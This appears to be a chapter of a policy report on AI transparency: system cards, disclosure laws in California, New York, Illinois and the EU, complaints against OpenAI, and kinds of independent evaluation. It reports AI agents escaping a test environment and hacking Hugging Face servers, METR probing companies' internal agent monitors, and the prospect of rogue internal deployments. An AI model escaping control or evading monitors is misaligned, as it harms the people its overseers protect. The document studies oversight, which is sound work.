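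Tiers can also skew the public record. Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, a developer whose model crosses a threshold may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts consulted by the forum want more openness when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, since others need to check the claim and there is less to hide. Both ideas are sensible, but together they give the public more detail about reassuring results than about worrying ones.

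Trusted networks also exclude people who find mistakes without being invited to look. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts because Google had published its scores. If Google had shared them only with a few agencies, the comparison would have depended on someone at one of those agencies who thought of it and was free to publish it.

Tiers still seem better than the alternatives for material like the Plover disguise, provided that outsiders can see what is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses four options for reviews by outside evaluators who get access similar to an employee's: publishing nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A bare statement protects secrets, but readers may take it to mean that the review found no problems.

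They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive material but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and tell readers whether anything removed mattered to the conclusions. They also discuss a compromise for summary reports, in which the developer could block the findings but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review.

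Developers could label the gaps in their own system cards in the same way. Larkfield might print: "We removed the wording of two attacks because it would help attackers. Both attacks succeeded, and the failure rate above includes them." Readers would then know what kind of material is missing and why, and that the failure rate is complete. But a label like "commercially sensitive" can cover almost anything, and a dishonest developer can write a false one, so somebody independent would have to read the full text and confirm that the labels are accurate.

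### What the published documents contain

The Transparency Index is the broadest attempt to measure what companies publish. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main models and their practices. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their scores rose by about ten points on average during this process.

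The 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data (15%), usage data (25%) and computing power (26%). Only four companies had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none published enough for outsiders to repeat the safeguard tests.

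Gaps in release evidence affect some readers more than others. An insurer can't turn a failure rate into an expected loss without knowing how much people use the system. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so evaluators can't easily tell whether a system's score reflects skill or memorization.

The scoring in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is fairly strict. OpenAI described its training data as a mixture of public information and material from partners, users and human trainers, but it got no point because the description didn't make clear exactly how OpenAI had acquired the data. It did get a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block the crawler.

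The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the scores are not directly comparable because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Every company in the 2024 index had also submitted its own report, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

The totals also give every indicator equal weight, so disclosing the water used in training counts as much as publishing tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI got 80% of the points for safeguards and 60% for risks, but none for computing power or the properties of its training data. A reader worried about biological weapons therefore needs different parts of the index than a reader worried about copyright.

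In a study also from December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%. They had three AI models judge how fully public documents covered each topic, and gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. Although they also covered newer models in some cases, scores of 14 and 80 for the same company show how much these rankings depend on what researchers choose to count.

Their review of 100 model cards on Hugging Face is more useful for judging ordinary documentation. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and performance metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Liang and colleagues had earlier examined 32,111 model cards and, according to Zhu's summary, also found that developers filled in the template very unevenly.

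### Whether anyone reads them

All these studies measure what the documents contain. No published study appears to have measured who opens system cards, how much of them people read, or whether they change anybody's decision. Jankowski claims in *The model card as governance document* that almost no one reads model cards and that corporate customers rarely get past the first page. This may well be true, but Jankowski gives no data to support it.

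The nearest evidence comes from smaller studies of related documents. In a survey reported in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, readers were asked which parts of a model card they look at first, and the section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second. This gives some idea of what people look for once they open a card, but not of how many people open one.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a longer report with a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI use. The experiment collected 235 responses from 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Participants liked the card because they could understand it quickly, though some found it too simple for complex decisions.

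Developers could fill part of this gap with little effort by publishing how many people open each card and which sections they visit. Those figures wouldn't show whether the cards affect decisions. To find that out, researchers could ask a sample of corporate buyers what they read before signing and whether it changed the contract.

### Long reports and short ones

The 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 takes more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. Most people who know what is in it probably learned it from news stories, commentators such as Mowshowitz, or an AI-written summary.

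The reports are long for good reasons. A biologist can read the biology chapter and skip the rest, and an investigator can't recover a detail that nobody wrote down. Meta's footnote about the missing hacking challenges, for example, is one of the first details a shorter report would leave out.

But a developer can put an unfavorable result deep in a long report and truthfully claim to have disclosed it. A busy regulator or buyer may never find it, and the policy interviewees' complaint about time suggests this is a real problem.

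AI can help with long documents, though Wan and colleagues found that it makes different kinds of mistakes from people. They had an agent built on Claude 4 search for information about six companies alongside the human team. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information that people had missed on 13. It was best at collecting facts scattered across many pages. It did worst on questions about training data and computing power, which the researchers attributed to the need to read a few documents, such as model cards, in depth. It also returned plausible but irrelevant material, so experts had to check its work. Newer models are presumably better, but a 319-page system card requires the kind of in-depth reading that this agent did worst.

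The best format is probably a full record with a one- or two-page summary at the front. The summary should state the decision and its conditions, the worst results, any known gaps in the safeguards, and where to find the evidence for each. Its value depends on whether the developer includes the bad news. OpenAI did so in its launch-day summary for Astra, but Meta did not in its launch post for Muse Spark. A reader can check this in about ten minutes by searching the full record for its most worrying result and seeing whether the summary mentions it.

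## What the law requires developers to publish, file and keep

Until recently, developers published system cards voluntarily, and a company that published one late or not at all risked little more than bad press. California law now requires publication, the European Union requires detailed filings, and New York and Illinois will start enforcing similar rules on January 1, 2027.

California's law, SB 53, replaced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch" approach focused on transparency. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

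The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, classed as posing systemic risk, and for high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers of the general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: most powerful models | EU: high-risk systems |
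|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Mainly the companies that sell the systems |
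| Main documents | Safety framework, transparency report | Safety framework, transparency report | The same, plus a yearly audit | Safety framework, Model Report | Technical file |
| Report due | By release | By release | By release | By release, with a short grace period | Before sale |
| Who sees it | The public | The public; some filings go to the state | The public | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Authorities, on request |
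| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

Some of these dates and details could still change. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules. The EU's high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

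In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California was still enforcing its own rules in September 2026, when its attorney general said the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

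### What a report has to contain

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A company below the revenue threshold doesn't have to include test results. Its report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

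A large developer has to add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains all of this counts as the report. Larkfield's card for Tern would probably meet the requirement, and so would a much worse one, because the law doesn't require developers to report which snapshot they tested, how many runs they did or how they elicited the model's capabilities. A developer could meet the legal standard and still fail most of the STREAM criteria.

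The European Model Report must contain far more. Commitment 7 of the Code of Practice requires a developer to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead. The report includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant tests, so that officials can judge the transcripts themselves. It is in effect a readiness report, and it includes the element that Reed and colleagues found missing, a statement of what would change the conclusion.

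The public doesn't normally get to read the Model Report. The developer gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report at release and complete it up to 15 business days later. Few outsiders can therefore check the Model Report, though it is more detailed than the California report, which anyone can read and criticise.

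The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but the AI Act is mandatory, so Meta has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. These include testing its models, reducing systemic risks and keeping technical documentation ready for the AI Office.

California requires some filings that the public never sees. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, though the developer can propose another reasonable schedule. They give state officials some information about models that are never released.

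Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year. When they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would have helped with only some of the silent changes that Zhu found. The law requires a justification but not a list of edits, so a company could defend a revision in general terms and leave readers to find the weakened clauses themselves.

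### What a developer has to keep

Suppose Larkfield deletes its 400 transcripts a week after releasing Tern. SB 53 probably doesn't forbid this, because its only retention rule for test evidence covers redactions from published documents and doesn't apply to material that was never in them. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

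Signatories of the European code must keep records of their models' evaluations and safeguards for ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Even these records may not include every raw transcript, but they would give an investigator much more evidence.

The rules for high-risk systems also cover daily operation. The provider must keep a technical file for ten years after putting the system on the market, describing how it designed, trained and tested the system. The system must also log events automatically, and the companies that sell and use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a slow investigation. If an applicant learns in February that a hiring system wrongly rejected her the previous July, the log of her application may be gone, although the technical file will still exist.

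### Which incidents count

California's deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
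- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The October break-in at the hospital supplier fits none of these. A person directed the attack, so Larkfield didn't lose control of Tern, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if a patient had died because supplies didn't arrive, California's wording wouldn't obviously require a report. Under the European code, Larkfield would have ten days to report an incident in which its model led, directly or indirectly, to a death, and two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

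California's definition did not cover the first major incident that tested it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, but the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

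New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days, and Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the same 72 hours for Illinois. But both states borrowed California's core definitions, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not have triggered the deadline there either. Lawmakers would gain more by widening the definition than by shortening the deadline.

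The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It's less clear whether this applies to an experimental model that the developer hasn't yet put on the market.

### Penalties, audits and a voluntary accord

SB 53's penalties are small for the companies it covers. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in under an hour. Under the EU's rules, the Commission could fine the same company $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and restrict or withdraw it from the market. These powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, but models on sale before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

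A penalty also has little effect if nobody can detect the violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), complained that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national standard, but the criticism seems right. Most breaches of a safety framework happen inside the company, and the company's own public summary is unlikely to reveal them.

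From January 1, 2028, Illinois's frontier AI law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the rest of the industry in lobbying against the law.

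The auditor will compare each company with that company's own framework. If Larkfield had promised to test Tern on 40 tasks and tested it on 30, the auditor should notice. If it had promised to test on five easy ones and done so, it would pass. (How auditors work, and how independent they really are, matters at least as much as the duty to hire one.)

Six companies have promised the White House to have auditors sooner. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

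| By | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

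A company could meet all of these deadlines without publishing any release evidence. It has to announce only the roadmap, and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Still, the accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them, and it includes Nvidia, known mainly for chips.

### Reports that came late or not at all

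In 2025, while publication was still optional, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without an accompanying model card or system card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and called it experimental. The first model card appeared on April 16 and had little detail. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card on August 20. All three companies had signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to be open about how they manage risk.

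SB 53 covers some of these cases more clearly than others. It would have removed Google's excuse, because a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to third parties, whatever it calls the release. Google might have tried to use the exception for releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that would have been hard to justify when the users were the general public. xAI's six-week delay would clearly have violated the law if Grok 4 was above the computing threshold.

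It is harder to tell whether the law would have required a report for GPT-4.1. The law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models instead of leaving the definition to the company. But OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power it uses, so if it skipped a report today because a model was below the threshold, outsiders couldn't check whether that was true.

Most of the big releases since the law took effect have come with their reports. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and the cards for Fable 5 and Astra were also available at launch. Muse Spark is less clear because its report is dated 20 days after the announcement. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the law, since Anthropic and OpenAI also usually published on time in 2025, and the EU's rules had started to apply that August. Finding out would require comparing all covered releases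 before and after January 2026.

Critics complained in 2025 that there was no report, but in 2026 they have read the reports and argue that the companies broke their own rules.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) covers the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

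The framework calls for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do when the model reaches High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

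Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

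That last point seems the strongest. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy openly in this way. Instead, it put the condition in the system card for the model in question, so it interpreted the rule when the rule was inconvenient. The timing doesn't prove that the interpretation is wrong, though. If the Safety Advisory Group had always read the framework this way, its earlier minutes would show it, but only the attorney general could make OpenAI produce them.

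The law has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they tend to be more careful about penalising someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 protects statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith, but only against claims that they were misleading, and the main accusation here is that OpenAI failed to do something.

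No public finding or penalty appears to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so nobody outside the office knows whether the state rejected the complaint, is still working on it or never took it up. Other developers have therefore received no guidance from the complaint on how clear their frameworks need to be.

In September, the Midas Project made the simpler accusation that OpenAI had not followed its Frontier Governance Framework, a second document it published in May 2026 to meet SB 53's requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain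 no such tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations, which would cost OpenAI at most $1 million each.

OpenAI again said it was confident it complies. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would satisfy a promise to assign them, but SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries and results of the risk assessments done under their frameworks. This complaint is harder to answer than the first because it depends much less on interpreting an ambiguous sentence, and anyone can search the three cards for a tier.

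When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, it relied on older laws. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether Larkfield had to publish a new report when it loosened Tern's hacking filter in August without changing the weights.

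The law's text suggests that it didn't. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original training and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". All of these change the model's weights, but adding a separate filter does not, so a lawyer for Larkfield would say that the company changed its product and kept the same model.

The law's purpose supports a broader reading that would require a new report. The report has to summarise the developer's risk assessments, and Larkfield's assessment relied on the old filter, so after August 5 the published report described protections that no longer existed. If a developer could remove every safeguard the day after release without owing a new report, the original would be of little use. Even so, I expect that a court asked to impose a penalty would prefer the narrower reading, and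 most lawyers advising Larkfield would probably expect the same.

Giving a model more computing power for each task raises the same problem. Suppose Larkfield lets Tern work ten times as long on each task, and it now solves 34 of the 40 hacking tasks instead of 26. The weights are identical, and the extra computing power doesn't count towards the legal threshold, which concerns training. Yet customers now have a model that is much better at breaking into networks, and the published score is out of date.

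The European code handles both cases better because its test is whether the developer's reasons for releasing the model still hold. It lists further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use as changes that can require an updated Model Report. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it generally has to finish updating the report before customers get the new version.

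| Change to Tern | New report in California? | Updated Model Report under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| More training that adds hacking skills | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Ten times the computing budget, 34 of 40 tasks solved | Unclear, probably not | Yes |
| Looser hacking filter | Probably not | Yes, if it undermines the case for release |
| Corrected comma in the system prompt | No | No |

The EU also uses a numerical threshold for modified models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to apply, but changing a filter would never reach it because that takes almost no compute.

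California's SB 53 offers two partial protections. If Larkfield committed in its framework to a new assessment whenever safeguards change, the law requires the company to carry it out. OpenAI's framework includes a commitment of this kind. But a developer can avoid the duty by promising less. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Larkfield's card was true when the company published it in June, and the law doesn't clearly require anyone to correct a statement that later becomes untrue.

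New York's financial regulator could settle the question for the state's own law by adopting triggers like those Abraham and Bucknall suggest, if its rulemaking power allows that. Under those triggers, Larkfield would have had to publish a line about its filter in August, two months before the break-in.

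## Independent checks on a developer's own reports

Larkfield chose Tern's 40 hacking tasks, ran the tests, wrote the reports and makes money from the release. Under these conditions, a report can be too favourable even if everyone involved is honest. Staff have more reason to check a bad result for mistakes than a good one, especially when the launch is a week away. If they check bad results more carefully, most of the remaining mistakes will favour the company. The engineer who noticed the 30 crashed runs acted against this incentive, because repeating them could only raise Tern's score and make it look more dangerous.

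Outsiders can correct for this, and both Illinois's law and the White House Accord call for outside auditors. But people use "independent check" to mean several different activities, some of which would miss problems that others would easily find.

### Four kinds of outside check

Most outside evaluators so far have tested a model through an API. They choose their own tasks, so they can find dangerous abilities or bad behaviour that the developer missed, but they learn much less about what happens inside the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that this testing misses many risks from a developer's internal use of its models, because those risks depend on what the models can access and who monitors them.

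Other outsiders review the developer's report and look for weak arguments. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. A good reviewer can notice that a conclusion rests on an untested assumption, but usually starts from evidence the company chose to include.

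An auditor checks a company against a written standard, so an audit can catch skipped steps but not a weak standard.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators have nearly the same access as an employee and usually work in the company's offices. They can compare the written account with what happens in practice and ask more questions when the two don't match.

| | API test | Review of the report | Audit | Embedded assessment |
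|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, sometimes without safeguards | The report, perhaps with unpublished evidence | Records and staff relevant to the standard | Internal systems, staff and documents |
| Time | Days or weeks | Weeks | Weeks or months, often yearly | Up to three weeks so far, but could be continuous |
| Who pays | The developer, a government or the evaluator | The developer or the reviewer | Usually the developer | So far, the evaluator |
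| Control over publication | Varies; some developers have had to approve reports | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the law or contract | The evaluator writes; the developer can remove secrets |
| Best at detecting | Abilities and behaviour the developer missed | Conclusions that don't follow | Broken promises | Gaps between the report and daily practice |
| Meaning of a clean result | These tasks revealed no problem | The conclusions fit the evidence shown | The company met the standard | The evaluators found no problem where they could look |

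A check that the developer pays for can still have value, just as companies pay the firms that audit their accounts. The bigger danger is that an evaluator will lose the next contract after writing an unfavorable report. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face incident, in line with its standard policy, but AI companies have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Readers of most evaluation reports can't take such arrangements into account because, as Staufer and colleagues found, the reports hardly ever disclose who chose and paid the evaluators.

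### An evaluator who never sees the bad runs

Suppose Larkfield builds a successor, Tern 2, and tests whether it attacks systems that its instructions put off limits. In 400 of the 500 tests, the task takes less than an hour and Tern 2 never breaks the rule. In the other 100, the task lasts a full day and Tern 2 breaks the rule 12 times. Larkfield calls the long tests a pilot, leaves them out, and reports no violations in 400 tests. It then gives an outside evaluator the correct snapshot, with a matching hash, and the transcripts of all 400 tests.

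That package contains no false statements. Finding no violations in 400 independent runs puts the upper bound on the violation rate at about 0.75%, which may well be right for short tasks, but the rate on day-long tasks is around 12%.

An evaluator with API access might find the problem anyway, though it won't learn that Larkfield already knew about it. If the evaluator runs 20 day-long tasks similar to Larkfield's, it has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it runs only short tasks, it will probably see none, and its report will seem to confirm Larkfield's.

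A reviewer will find that the report's conclusion fits the 400 transcripts. A careful reviewer would notice that all the tasks were short and ask about longer ones, but would have to trust Larkfield's answer. Whether an auditor finds the omission depends on the wording of the standard. Larkfield passes if the rule is "test the model before release", but if the rule is "report every run on the release snapshot", the auditor can compare the report with Larkfield's computing records and find that 100 runs are missing.

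Embedded evaluators have the best chance, because they could look at the system that starts the test runs or hear about the pilot from an engineer. They could still miss it if their agreement doesn't cover that system, or if they spend their three weeks on something else.

The evaluator can rely much less on luck by asking for a list of every run that Larkfield started, taken from a system that the test team can't edit. The list needs only a date, a snapshot and a status for each run, so Larkfield would reveal few secrets by sharing it. A named executive should sign a statement that the list is complete. If the company has left anything out, that statement is false, which is easier to prove and punish than selective reporting. Larkfield may have a good reason to exclude the 100 runs, such as a broken practice network, but the evaluator should see those runs before accepting that reason.

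Evaluators have faced milder versions of this problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had to ask OpenAI for a more complete set of transcripts when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company may have limited that investigation.

### What METR did inside the companies

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. METR thought one weakness would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an ordinary API test would almost certainly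 have missed it.

The pilot was small and covered a single area, and an Anthropic employee initiated it. METR's public account doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix something. A list of weaknesses found in three weeks also can't show how many remain.

In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. Two companies are a small sample, but they are among the most willing to let outsiders in. Monitoring is unlikely to be much better at companies that have never hosted such an exercise.

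METR's other project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was broader and less intensive. It came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

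This report wasn't tied to any release, so it could cover models that the companies had not put on sale.

METR also described its publishing terms in unusual detail. The companies had no right to approve the public report, a right that some of METR's earlier agreements had given developers. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could publish. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

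The companies could also leave unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information. If a fifth company had joined, done badly and left, the published report could look the same. There is no evidence that this happened, but under these terms readers can't rule it out. METR could fix this next time by naming every participant at the start. It has since run a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

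### How an embedded assessment could work

The pilots left most of the arrangements to negotiation between METR and each company. In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, go through seven questions that the two sides should settle before an assessment starts:

| Question | Their recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
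| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should an assessment last? | It should be continuous |
| When should it take place? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection |
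| What should the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

Tern illustrates the case for continuous access. An evaluator who visited Larkfield only in June and December would have examined the old filter on the first visit and returned two months after the break-in. Regular visits also give a company time to tidy up beforehand. Other industries already accept permanent inspectors, and the US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear plant. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length, but don't consider them equivalent.

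The company would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for, unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. This rule would help in the case of Tern 2, because Larkfield would have to hand over the list of runs or explain why it wouldn't. It would help more if the evaluators also published the refusals.

Escalation is the weakest part of the scheme, although this is hard to avoid while assessments are voluntary. If the head of safety ignores a finding, the evaluators can go to the board, but the board has the same interest in the launch. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved problems to reach a government body eventually, but acknowledge that this may make companies less willing to take part. In the meantime, the company would have to publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the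 others.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised ongoing access. These are still promises, and their value will depend on the details in the table. For example, a company could give evaluators desks and laptops without giving them access to the system that lists the test runs.

### Secrets, goodwill and too few people

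Companies worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, sometimes just by overhearing conversations or seeing other people's screens. Companies can limit this with supervised rooms, company laptops, logged access and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator under such restrictions could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival. This seems to answer most of the worry about secrets. But heavy supervision also discourages candor, because an engineer is unlikely to mention a missing batch of tests in front of a company escort.

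A frank report can also end up in court. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Some of this risk is unavoidable, since a check that could never embarrass a company would have little use. But under a voluntary system, only the companies that agree to a check run the risk. This is a good argument for requiring embedded assessments by law once evaluators have more experience with them.

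A more serious objection is that METR depends on the companies' goodwill, and its own account supports this. METR writes that it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the option to leave silently and how hard it pushed back on removals. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice. But avoiding comparisons is worrying, because a regulator or buyer would want to know which of the four companies had the worst monitoring.

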